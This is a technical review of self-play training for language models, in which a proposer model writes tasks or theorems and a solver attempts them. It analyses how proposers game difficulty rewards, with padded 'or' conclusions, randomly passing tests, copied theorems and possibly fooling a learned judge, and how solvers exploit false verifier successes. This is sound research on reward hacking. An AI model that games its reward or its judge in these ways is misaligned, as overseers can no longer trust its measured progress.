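If the verifier wrongly accepts 26% of attempts at an impossible task, that task earns the proposer as much on average as any real task can. Under GRPO, one false success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other attempts gets −0.38, so the solver learns to repeat the answer that the verifier wrongly accepted. This raises the solver's apparent success rate and, at first, the proposer's reward.

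Making more attempts doesn't help. With 64 attempts per task and a 2% error rate, 73% of samples contain a false success, and the average reward for Task A rises to 0.71. Requiring at least two successes works better, because a 2% error rate produces two or more false successes in only about 1% of eight-attempt samples. However, this rule also excludes more hard but valid tasks. One with a true success rate of 5% would qualify about 6% of the time instead of 34%. Using p(1 − p) as the reward also reduces the gain from a false success, since one success in eight earns 0.109, less than half the maximum. These figures assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If it always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, a higher threshold offers little protection.

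### What an ideal proposer could do

A proposer can game a difficulty reward even if every attempt is graded correctly. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) presents a system in which a proposer inserts bugs into software and a solver repairs them. The proposer's best strategy is derived in the appendix. The reward favours tasks with a low but non-zero success rate, and with eight attempts the best target is about 20%. Any trick that keeps the solver near 20% is therefore optimal for the proposer, including tricks that teach the solver nothing.

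One such trick is a test that passes at random. A developer could require each test to give the same result when repeated, but the proposer could get round this by calculating a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code. The same code would then get the same result every time, but which solutions passed would still depend on luck.

A proposer with less freedom could keep adjusting one feature of a task. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves. It can also chain tasks together and require the solver to get them all right, adding more as the solver improves. If the solver gets each task right 60% of the time, it completes a chain of three 22% of the time. At 80% per task, a chain of seven gives 21%, and at 95%, a chain of 31 gives 20%. The solver does learn from this, but only one narrow skill.

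The appendix shows that these strategies exist, but not that proposers learn them during training. According to the appendix, even a superintelligent proposer might not design them if it was unaware of its own setting.

### One model in three roles

Bailey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what proposers learn in training. They used Lean, which checks proofs mechanically, so false successes are unlikely to explain their results. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts a proposer, a solver and a judge from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. One round goes as follows.

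1. For each of the 3,323 target theorems that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer sees the target and writes a related theorem that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every proposed theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The judge compares each proposed theorem with its target and gives it a score.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of harder theorems, and the proposer trains on the reward below. The judge doesn't train.

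reward = difficulty × judge's score

The difficulty term is 1 − s, where s is the measured success rate. It is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The judge's score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion runs from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0, so the score runs from 0 to 8. The system then rescales the rewards in each batch to between 0 and 1.

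The table applies the formula, before rescaling, to four invented theorems. It assumes that none of them is among the easiest 30%.

| Proposed theorem | Solved | Difficulty term | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and clear | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Relevant, moderately complex, with a redundant premise | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 3.5 |
| Relevant, with several unrelated alternatives in the conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
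| Clear but unrelated to the target | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |

Adding the judge to the difficulty term moves the relevant and clear theorem from the lowest reward of the four to the highest. But because the judge adds up its ratings, a clear theorem with no connection to the target still gets half the maximum score. The formula therefore penalizes convoluted conclusions much more than irrelevance.

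*CompassPlay*'s proposer earned rewards by copying the theorem in its prompt. A proposer can't easily do that here, because the solver hasn't proved that theorem and will probably fail all eight attempts at a copy, making the difficulty term 0.

### What happened without the judge

Bailey and colleagues reran the system with only the difficulty term as the proposer's reward. After about 4 million generated attempts, the proposer began writing many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. By the usual measure of a curriculum, this looked like an improvement because the solver had more to train on.

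Most of the new theorems ended in the chains of alternatives joined by "or" described in the first section. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have such a conclusion, but by then over 80% of the proposer's did, and its conclusions had become nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. For one target about side lengths, the full system was still writing a relevant theorem after 195 rounds. That theorem assumed a particular order of the lengths, which is useful because a proof of the target has to treat the possible orders as separate cases. Without the judge, the proposer wrote a convoluted series of alternatives for the same target.

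A likely reason "or" is so convenient is that a provable theorem stays provable when the proposer adds another alternative to its conclusion, because a proof of any one alternative is enough. The addition can still make a proof harder to find, since the solver has to work out which alternative to prove. A proposer can thus adjust the success rate with little risk of making the theorem impossible to prove. This resembles the strategy of adjusting one feature of a task, which *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* had described in theory.

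Bailey and colleagues' main run generated over 6 billion tokens and went through the targets more than 230 times. A run that stopped after 2 or 3 million attempts would have shown little sign of the problem, which fits their view that earlier runs were too short to reveal it.

### A large change in the theorems, a small one in the results

The degradation had a much smaller effect on what the solver could prove. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of target theorems each run had proved at least once and estimated where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 of the 3,323 theorems.

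Removing the judge lowered the estimated final level by 1.6%, which is close to the uncertainty of the method. Refitting the main run's curve to random halves of its data gave estimates with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run also lowered the estimate by 1.6%. If the 1.1% is in percentage points and the estimate without the judge is equally uncertain, the gap between the two estimates is about one standard deviation. Refitting also measures only the uncertainty in fitting a curve to one run, and a second training run might differ by more.

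The paper also cites as evidence that the run with the judge was ahead at every point in training, but the measure is a running total that can't fall, so an early lead can last without any further advantage. If the judge was already helping before 4 million attempts, that early benefit can't have come from preventing a collapse that had not yet happened. The judge may instead have steered the proposer towards more relevant theorems from the start.

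The full system's estimated final level was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The judge accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of that improvement, depending on whether the 7% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The gamed reward produced the rest, and a proposer trained on it also beat one that wasn't trained.

Several things may have limited the harm. The solver kept practising on the targets themselves, the theorems it had already proved still counted towards the total, and the proposer's prompt always included an unsolved target. When Bailey and colleagues removed the judge and also took the targets out of the prompt, self-play gave no improvement over reinforcement learning alone.

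One of the paper's headline comparisons needs similar care. After 6.3 million attempts, the system had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model. But the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the system had made about 1,900 per target, counting its attempts at the proposer's theorems. A fairer sign of progress is that the system proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning alone had never solved, although by then it had made about twice as many attempts as reinforcement learning alone.

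### When the solver stops varying its answers

A proposer can also lose its reward because the solver's attempts stop varying, even when nothing is wrong with the task. Suppose there are two ways to approach a theorem, only one of which works, and the solver picks each half the time. Its success rate is 50%. If training makes the solver always pick the same approach, the rate for the same theorem becomes 0% or 100%, and the difficulty term is 0 either way.

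Researchers measure this variation by entropy, which is higher when the model's next word is harder to predict. Bailey and colleagues trained one version of the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly and its success rates clustered at 0 and 1, so the proposer had almost no reward to learn from. The solver's final level was essentially the same as with CISPO and no proposer. This version included the judge, but the judge can't help when the difficulty term is 0 for nearly every theorem.

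With Bailey and colleagues' usual training method, entropy stayed stable and the proposer kept learning. Without a proposer, the same method lost entropy, though more slowly than CISPO. They suggest that the proposer and solver support each other, because new theorems keep the solver's attempts varied and varied attempts give the proposer a usable reward.

The sequence of events fits this account, but the experiment doesn't isolate entropy as the cause, because the two methods also differ in their learning rates and in which theorems they train on. A more direct test would add to CISPO either an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model. The paper recommends such additions for group-based methods but doesn't test them.

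The solver stops improving both with CISPO and in the gamed run, but the success rates differ. With CISPO, the solver had hardly any theorems with a suitable success rate, while in the gamed run it had plenty but gained little from them.

### Earlier signs in theorem proving

Researchers had seen milder forms of the problem a year earlier. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a single model to write and prove theorems. The proposer takes a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a new theorem. The solver tries to prove the new theorem 32 times. The proposer then trains on the theorems that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, provided the proof used the given lemma.

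Dong and Ma did not trust this difficulty rule on its own. They added a filter to stop the model from writing "artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals". For each theorem, the filter calculates

length of the shortest correct proof / length of the theorem

and removes the lowest-scoring fifth. A 100-character theorem with a 300-character proof scores 3, while a padded 900-character theorem with a 450-character proof scores 0.5. The filter catches statements that are long for the amount of proof they need. But it compares theorems only with one another, so if all of them became bloated, it would still remove only a fifth.

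In early experiments, the proposer also drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when the theorem in its prompt came from number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to their data, which contained many inequalities. In their remedy, each unsolved problem adds weight to the most similar new theorem, up to a limit, so a neglected topic with many unsolved problems gains influence over what the proposer learns.

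With these safeguards, Dong and Ma's system proved 28.5% of a large collection of theorems, about twice the previous best. Dong and Ma already link degradation to the length of training, explaining that a run of more than 50 rounds needs a carefully designed reward to keep the theorems varied and relevant, whereas an earlier system had run for only five. But they don't measure the drift, and their ablations don't remove the filter or the weighting, so the contribution of each is unknown.

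The comparison also qualifies Bailey and colleagues' claim to have trained for much longer than earlier work. The *STP* run in Lean lasted 48 rounds, with a much larger collection of theorems to cover in each, and generated 51.3 billion tokens, more than eight times as many as theirs. If degradation depends on how many rounds of feedback a proposer receives, Bailey and colleagues' run was the longer test. *STP* also periodically retrained its model from the original one to restore forgotten proof skills, which may have undone some of the proposer's drift as well.

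On the 3,323 targets, Self-Guided Self-Play overtook *STP* after about a million attempts. The systems differ in how they train the solver and in what they show the proposer, so the result doesn't establish that a judge works better than a filter. The two reports of degradation also aren't fully independent, because Dong and Ma worked on both papers.

### The judge as another target

One objection to adding a judge is that the proposer can learn to exploit it too. Proposers can exploit rewards other than difficulty. In *CompassPlay*, rewarding gradient alignment led the proposer to copy theorems, which it rarely did under a plain difficulty reward.

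Bailey and colleagues report no such exploitation. The judge's average score started high and stayed high, and the theorems remained about as long as the targets, with few alternatives joined by "or". Because the reward is a product, a theorem the judge scores highly still earns nothing unless the solver sometimes proves it. They also found that as the solver came closer to proving a target, it had more suitable practice theorems for that target, as one would expect if those theorems were useful steps.

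None of this rules out exploitation. A judge that the proposer had learned to fool would also give high scores. The lack of long conclusions and alternatives is weak evidence against exploitation, because the judge's instructions penalise those features. Bailey and colleagues wrote the instructions after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's theorems and looked for flaws to penalise. A new kind of bad theorem could therefore pass until somebody read enough examples to spot it. The supply of practice theorems near a solved target could have grown because the solver was getting better at the topic and so proved more theorems about it, whether or not they helped it solve the target.

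The judge was also a modest model, and it originally produced scores in the required format only 54.7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, which raised that figure above 99% but did not necessarily improve its judgement. They then kept it frozen. They say a frozen judge is probably not enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful step will change as the solver improves. The J-Zero results are consistent with this, since its solver levelled off when its judge was frozen.

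They propose training the judge on the solver's later results, for example by giving high marks to theorems that were soon followed by a proof of the target. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) already updates a learned reward in a similar way. It replaces the solver's attempts with a probe, a small predictor of whether a task is at the right difficulty. The paper acknowledges that a proposer may exploit any learned reward, and it uses tasks that the probe rates highly but the solver fails as negative examples for the next probe.

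That correction is relatively easy because running the solver shows whether the probe predicted difficulty correctly. Usefulness is harder to check because a target may take many rounds to solve, or never be solved. Even when the solver finds a proof, it is unclear which earlier practice theorems helped.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* recommends against training the proposer all the way to its best strategy. It suggests basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code or documents and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, while still letting it learn to write valid tasks and judge their difficulty. These limits give the proposer less chance to discover shortcuts, but they also make it harder for it to keep up with an improving solver.

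## Whether a proposer needs outside problems, and whether training it helps

Basing tasks on real code or documents limits what a proposer can exploit, but it means giving up a training loop that needs no outside data. Keeping the proposer close to its original instructions raises the question of why developers should train it at all. Researchers disagree on both points, and most experiments so far are too small to settle either.

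### Starting from one trivial program

The main evidence that a proposer can do without outside problems comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their loop starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Programs can express any computation, so in principle a proposer never runs out of tasks, and running them in Python gives the answers. They add that a model that has become more capable than people may learn little from tasks written by people.

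The best 7-billion-parameter model trained with the loop averaged 61.6 on three coding tests, compared with 61.3 for the best rival trained on curated coding problems. Its average on six maths tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, but three of the four rivals trained on curated maths problems did better, with the best averaging 45.8. The loop raised the overall average of Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model, by 3.2 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems raised it by 4.5.

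The improvement looks reliable. Across three runs of the same loop in *CompassPlay*, the average score rose by about 10 points on coding and 7 on a slightly different set of maths tests.

However, "zero data" describes only this stage of training. The starting model had already learned from a huge amount of text and code, and this background affected the results. A version specialised in coding was 3.6 points behind the general version in maths before this stage and 0.7 points ahead after it. People also designed the three types of task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program from examples. When Zhao and colleagues removed the program-writing tasks, the overall average fell from 46.8 to 43.8, and with output prediction alone it was 43.3.

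### When useful tasks run out

Pu and colleagues used only output prediction, and their loop ran short of useful tasks even with a strict validity gate. In one stable run, the solver improved quickly for 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It improved more slowly until about step 440, mostly by practising on stored problems, and then stagnated. Late in another stable run, fewer than 1% of the 128 proposals per step were eligible for training, which is about one new task per step.

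Pu and colleagues conclude that the proposals no longer matched the solver's ability. An overly strict gate would be another explanation, but when they let through up to 20% of invalid proposals, the eligible share stayed flat. If most proposals had been failing the gate, the share should have risen to nearly a fifth.

This may have happened because training pushed the proposer past the useful range of difficulty, not because the supply was exhausted. The proposer's reward, 1 − p, was highest for tasks the solver never solved. A reward that drops to zero at p = 0 might have kept the loop going longer without outside tasks. Pu and colleagues instead suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, but they didn't test either remedy.

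Zhao and colleagues' loop, which uses three types of task, shows less sign of running out of useful questions. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, collected 800 output-prediction questions from different points in its training and had the trained solver attempt each one eight times. The solver succeeded less often on later questions and gave longer answers to them. A proposer that could only repeat what the solver had mastered wouldn't produce this pattern, though harder questions aren't always more useful.

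Chae and colleagues found that, with only a few attempts per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the original ones. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-play may therefore mostly raise the probability of solutions that the model could already find. Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that self-play can't produce solutions to which the original model assigns zero probability. The same argument applies to reinforcement learning on problems written by people, so it isn't a reason to prefer outside problems, though it may be a reason to give the solver worked solutions from outside.

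### Showing the proposer what the solver can't yet do

The clearest evidence that a proposer needs outside problems comes from theorem proving. Bailey and colleagues normally show their proposer an unsolved target theorem whenever it writes new theorems. In one experiment, they replaced the target in the prompt with a fixed instruction and rewarded the proposer only for difficulty. The proposer still wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver but provable, yet the solver proved no more targets than it did with reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

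This version also lacked the judge, which can't rate a theorem's relevance without a target. But the judge's absence can't explain the failure, because the version with targets in the prompt and no judge clearly beat reinforcement learning alone. The failure came from leaving the targets out of the prompt, presumably because a hard theorem from elsewhere in mathematics rarely helps to prove a particular target.

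The result does not directly contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings, because the two groups measured different things. Bailey and colleagues counted how many of 3,323 particular theorems the solver had proved. Zhao and colleagues tested general skill at coding and maths, which a wide range of exercises might improve. A proposer probably needs to see the target problems when developers want those particular problems solved, but may not need to when they want broad improvement. *GASP*, a 2026 system for coding that *CompassPlay* cites, also guides its proposer with hard "goalpost" problems.

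### Adding a few thousand human examples

Yu and colleagues designed R-Few to test how much a small amount of human data could help. It uses a loop like R-Zero's but adds question-and-answer pairs from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 examples from the web. One version uses 1% of the collection, or about 2,320 examples, and the other uses 5%, or about 11,600.

1. The proposer first trains briefly to follow the required format.
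2. Before writing a question, it sees between zero and five human examples, chosen at random. With zero examples, it works as in R-Zero.
3. It earns the same reward as in R-Zero. (The paper also describes a measure of similarity to the human examples, but its reward formula leaves it out.)
4. The solver attempts both the new questions and the human ones, and trains on those with success rates between 30% and 70%. Human questions get extra weight.

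The proposer trains for five updates, then the solver for ten, and the cycle repeats until the solver has had 100 updates. The table gives average scores on five maths tests and four general reasoning tests. General-Reasoner is an existing model trained on the whole collection.

| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
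| R-Few, 1% | about 2,320 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, the larger model scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero and slightly higher than General-Reasoner. The abstract describes the 3.0 points as a gain in maths, but it matches the average gain over all nine tests. The average gain on the five maths tests is 3.4. Two tests, AMC and GPQA-Diamond, account for more than half of the overall gain, and the table has no error bars.

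The examples also seem to have kept the questions varied. In R-Zero, a measure of how many different word pairs the questions contained fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions became extremely long. R-Few's questions stayed stable in length and variety. The choice of examples also gave some control over what the solver learned. When Yu and colleagues drew examples from a single subject, the solver usually improved most in that subject.

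R-Few's 11,600 human examples are few only in comparison with the full collection. Two of the maths-trained models that Zhao and colleagues compared with their own had learned from 8,500 problems each. The R-Few comparison also lacks a solver trained directly on the same examples with no proposer. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from guiding the proposer and how much from extra practice on problems with reliable answers.

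### Drawing questions from documents

A developer can also supply documents instead of problems. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer writes questions based on documents from a large collection, which the paper calls a "near-inexhaustible external environment", and the answers come from the documents. This gives the proposer information that the solver lacks, whereas in a closed loop both roles usually start from the same model and know the same things.

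As Yu and colleagues present it, the proposer's reward for a valid question is

exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

If each of the solver's attempts is either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and about 0.37 when it succeeds one time in eight. A valid but unsolvable question, which the solver always fails, still gets a reward of about 0.04.

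On the nine tests in the table above, *SPICE* scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one. It beat R-Zero with both models but beat the 5% version of R-Few only with the smaller one. Yu and colleagues ran R-Few and R-Zero themselves but took the *SPICE* scores from the *SPICE* paper, so small differences may come from different setups.

Documents may help because they introduce topics the proposer wouldn't generate and because they provide better answers than R-Zero's majority vote. To separate these effects, researchers could give the proposer the documents but label its questions by majority vote. If the gain disappeared, the better answers would explain most of it.

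### Leaving the proposer untrained

Without training, the proposer would have no incentive to game a reward. The simplest test is to train only the solver and keep asking the model for new tasks. The table compares this setup with normal training in three experiments.

| System and starting model | Test | Proposer not trained | Proposer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, original experiment, Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 54.8 | 55.2 |
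| | Maths | 36.0 | 38.4 |
| Absolute Zero, *CompassPlay*'s runs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| | Maths | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| R-Few, Qwen3-8B-Base | Maths | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| | General reasoning | 37.4 | 38.9 |

The first two experiments differ on where training the proposer helps. Most of the benefit was in maths in the original experiment but in coding in *CompassPlay*'s runs, where the coding tests included the same kinds of task that the solver had practised. Both gains could easily be due to chance. The original maths average includes two AIME competitions, and four or five more correct answers on those would account for the whole 2.4-point gain. *CompassPlay* compares one run without proposer training to three runs with it. The 1.9-point gap in coding is larger than the standard deviation of those three runs (0.7), but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. In maths, the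 run without proposer training was ahead on four of the five tests and about 6 points behind on AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

In these two experiments, the proposer that is "not trained" still changes, because one model plays both roles and each update to the solver also changes the proposer. The proposer may write better programs simply because the model has become better at programming. The experiments therefore test whether the proposer needs its own reward, not whether it needs to change.

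Zhao and colleagues suggest that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of their system. The overall average fell by 1.4 points without that training, and by 3.0 points when the proposer was no longer shown its earlier tasks. They suspect that the two roles interfere with each other when one model learns both.

The evidence from R-Few appears stronger, because leaving the proposer untrained lowered the maths score by 3.0 points. The paper's text gives the loss as 1.9 points, but that figure matches the result of removing the initial format training. With human examples but no proposer training, the maths average was 68.0, barely above R-Zero's 67.6. The examples may therefore help mainly by changing what the proposer learns, though each of these figures appears to come from a single run. In *Skill Self-Play*, which also gives its proposer guidance, leaving the proposer untrained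 reduced the 6.5-point gain by 2.1 points.

### A frozen proposer in a long run

Bailey and colleagues trained separate models for the two roles, so they could freeze the proposer. The frozen proposer still saw the unsolved targets but never learned from the results. This version beat both reinforcement learning alone and the trained proposer that couldn't see the targets. However, it proved fewer targets than either version whose trained proposer could see them, including the one that had learned to game its reward.

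This seems to have happened because the number of new theorems suitable for training fell as the solver mastered the range that the frozen proposer could write. Once few were left, the system was doing little more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. A frozen proposer can still be a reasonable choice for a shorter run or a stronger model. Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, uses a fixed Gemini model to write practice theorems.

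Part of the advantage of training may come from teaching the proposer the right format. Bailey and colleagues' proposer initially wrote its theorem in a usable format only 51.5% of the time. Training corrected this, while a frozen proposer would presumably have kept producing unusable proposals nearly half the time. If they had first trained the proposer on format alone, as R-Few does, and then frozen it, the gap between the trained and frozen proposers might have been smaller.

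Freezing the proposer may also help keep the model's answers varied. Chae and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model in Zhao and colleagues' loop, and entropy fell more slowly, though higher entropy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model to settle on a few kinds of output.

They also changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a success rate of one half, which lowered final accuracy by 2%. They still call the proposer "the critical component for improvement" in their conclusion. The proposer can matter a great deal as a source of tasks even if the exact shape of its reward is less important.

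The proposer's reward probably matters more than whether the proposer is trained. In *CompassPlay*, training the proposer on the gradient reward raised scores by 3.4 points in coding and 2.3 in maths over leaving it untrained, while training it on the difficulty reward raised them only in coding. The gradient reward relied on 32 outside problems with solutions, so outside material may also be what makes training the proposer worthwhile.

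### Experiments that would settle the two questions

Researchers could test whether a proposer needs outside problems by using one set of problems with answers in four ways: in the proposer's prompt, in the solver's practice, in both, and for ordinary reinforcement learning with no proposer. A fifth system, the closed loop, would get none of the problems. All five would need the same computing budget and would have to run well past the point where Pu and colleagues' loop stagnated. Each should be evaluated on a fixed set of hard target problems and on general tests, since a closed loop might do well on one and badly on the other. The closed loop should also be run with a reward that gives nothing for unsolvable tasks, to show whether poor results come from a shortage of ideas or a badly chosen reward.

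A test of whether training the proposer helps should compare a trained proposer, a frozen one that already knows the format, and an untrained one that shares the solver's parameters, all with equal compute. In *CompassPlay*, the run without proposer training used almost as many GPU-hours as a normal run (70 compared with 71) because it still measured the success rate of every proposal. That measurement is meant for rewarding the proposer, and it took up most of a phase that accounts for 44% of a normal training step. Without that phase, the solver could train for up to 1.8 times as many steps with the same compute.

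If results vary between runs as much as they did for *CompassPlay*'s difficulty reward, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two versions would take roughly ten runs of each in coding and about twenty in maths. At 70 GPU-hours per run, twenty runs of each version would take about 2,800 GPU-hours.
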